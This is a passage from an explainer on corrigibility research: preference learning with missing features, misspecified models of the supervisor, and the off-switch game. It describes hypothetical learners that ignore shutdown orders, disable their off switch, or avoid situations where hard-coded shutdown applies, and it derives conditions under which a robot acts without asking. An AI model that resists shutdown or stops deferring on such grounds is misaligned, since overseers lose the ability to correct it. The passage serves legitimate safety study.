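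Superfluous features are safer than missing ones because they give the learner more ways to justify an order, and it eventually learns from further orders that their weights are near zero. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model of preferences. This reverses the usual advice about overfitting, because here a simpler model makes the learner overconfident.

### Can the learner detect the problem?

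Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The learner obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. It then fits weights to each order separately and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. With the right features, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the learner obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this improved the results of learners with missing features without harming the others.

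The test can only detect a serious shortage of features, though. If the learner has one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of it can be best, so the learner can't explain why a supervisor would choose most of the ten actions. With nine features, suitable weights can almost always make any of the ten actions best, for the same reason that each corner of a triangle is the furthest point in some direction. A learner that lacks one of the ten features would therefore almost always pass.

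Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives another case that the test misses. A learner fails to distinguish two actions, and whenever it tries to perform either, it performs the worse one. The supervisor always orders the better one. The learner predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but it keeps performing the worse action indefinitely, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

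In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that estimates how well the preferences it can represent explain a person's input, and learns little when none of them explains it well. Twelve people pushed the arm to correct it as it carried a cup. When they corrected something the robot could not represent, it ended up closer to the intended behaviour than a robot that learned from every push. When it could represent what they were correcting, the two did about equally well.

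In a separate set of demonstrations, people steered the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from those the robot confidently inferred that they were protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues regard this kind of confusion as a fundamental limit. When a robot can represent more preferences, one of them is more likely to roughly fit any single input, so a missing feature looks like slight noise. Making the model more complex, as Milli and colleagues recommend, therefore also makes its remaining gaps harder to find.

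Researchers disagree about what a learner should do with an order it can't explain. Milli and colleagues' learner starts obeying. Bobu and colleagues suggest discarding the input in some settings and asking for clarification in others. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) infers that it is missing a feature and tries to learn it. Discarding the input is right if the person made a mistake, but not if she knows something the robot doesn't, as with the 90-word reply. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves open how a robot could tell whether its features or its model of human error is wrong.

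### How wrong can the model of the supervisor be?

Maximum likelihood tolerates a wrong assumption about the amount of noise in a person's choices (β), but not about the kind of noise. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every person as noisily rational reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the people's biases did. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, and the learner infers that they prefer the small one.

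A learner can also be wrong about which options the supervisor had. If a reviewer picks a long reply because the short one failed to load, a learner that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers long replies. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the worst case, such a mistake makes a robot update towards the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so designers who can't avoid them all may be able to choose the safer ones.

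Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the human can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model, under an assumption called strong log-concavity. The assumption roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them towards vanilla. Many of the biases they simulated fit the assumption, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

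In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model of the supervisor can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Improving that model therefore helps reliably only under conditions that the learner can't easily check, and can't check at all from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't reveal values without further assumptions.

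### The off-switch game

A learner that isn't sure of its model could ask before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the robot off. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she blocks every harmful action and no others. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

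*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The benefit to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the benefit averages 30 when she does, so asking is worth 18 on average.

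The case for waiting weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact condition for a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait if and only if

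|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Suppose an action has an expected value of 10 and the human has β = 10. When σ = 20, the right-hand side is 20, so the robot waits. If the robot becomes more certain and σ falls to 10, the right-hand side is 5, so the robot acts without asking.

A learner that keeps only its best hypothesis has σ = 0, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might err, even if the second-best hypothesis was only slightly longer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. For an MDL learner to defer, it therefore has to average over several hypotheses instead of picking the shortest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so exaggerating the learner's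 uncertainty would not solve the problem.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Neth argues that the incentive to defer is fragile. Suppose Alice's benefit from the hotel lies between −10 and 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. In the original example, the threshold was 31 per cent. So whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, which may be as hard to specify correctly as the reward function that the uncertainty was supposed to replace. Neth adds that the argument for asking assumes an assistant that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and real systems may meet neither condition.

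Uncertainty also gives a learner only a temporary reason to defer. An essay on *fully updated deference* points out that an AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to learn it by observing people, but no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can. That is harmless if its model is right, but a learner whose model is missing a feature can become just as certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

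In one of Carey's games, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In a tenth of cases, a sign error in its program makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, and ignores an order to shut down afterwards. This leads to the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases. The theorem of Milli and colleagues doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that the learner's beliefs are correct.

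If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action, shut the system down if it disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the order applies if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the system has no incentive to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety objectives that rank above the task reward, so no expected benefit from the task can outweigh them.

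Under both proposals, the learner obeys certain orders without judging whether the supervisor is mistaken. That suits an order to stop when stopping is safe. If the company's model had to obey every reviewer's order about medicines in the same way, it would send the 90-word warning when told to, but it would also repeat every error the reviewers made.
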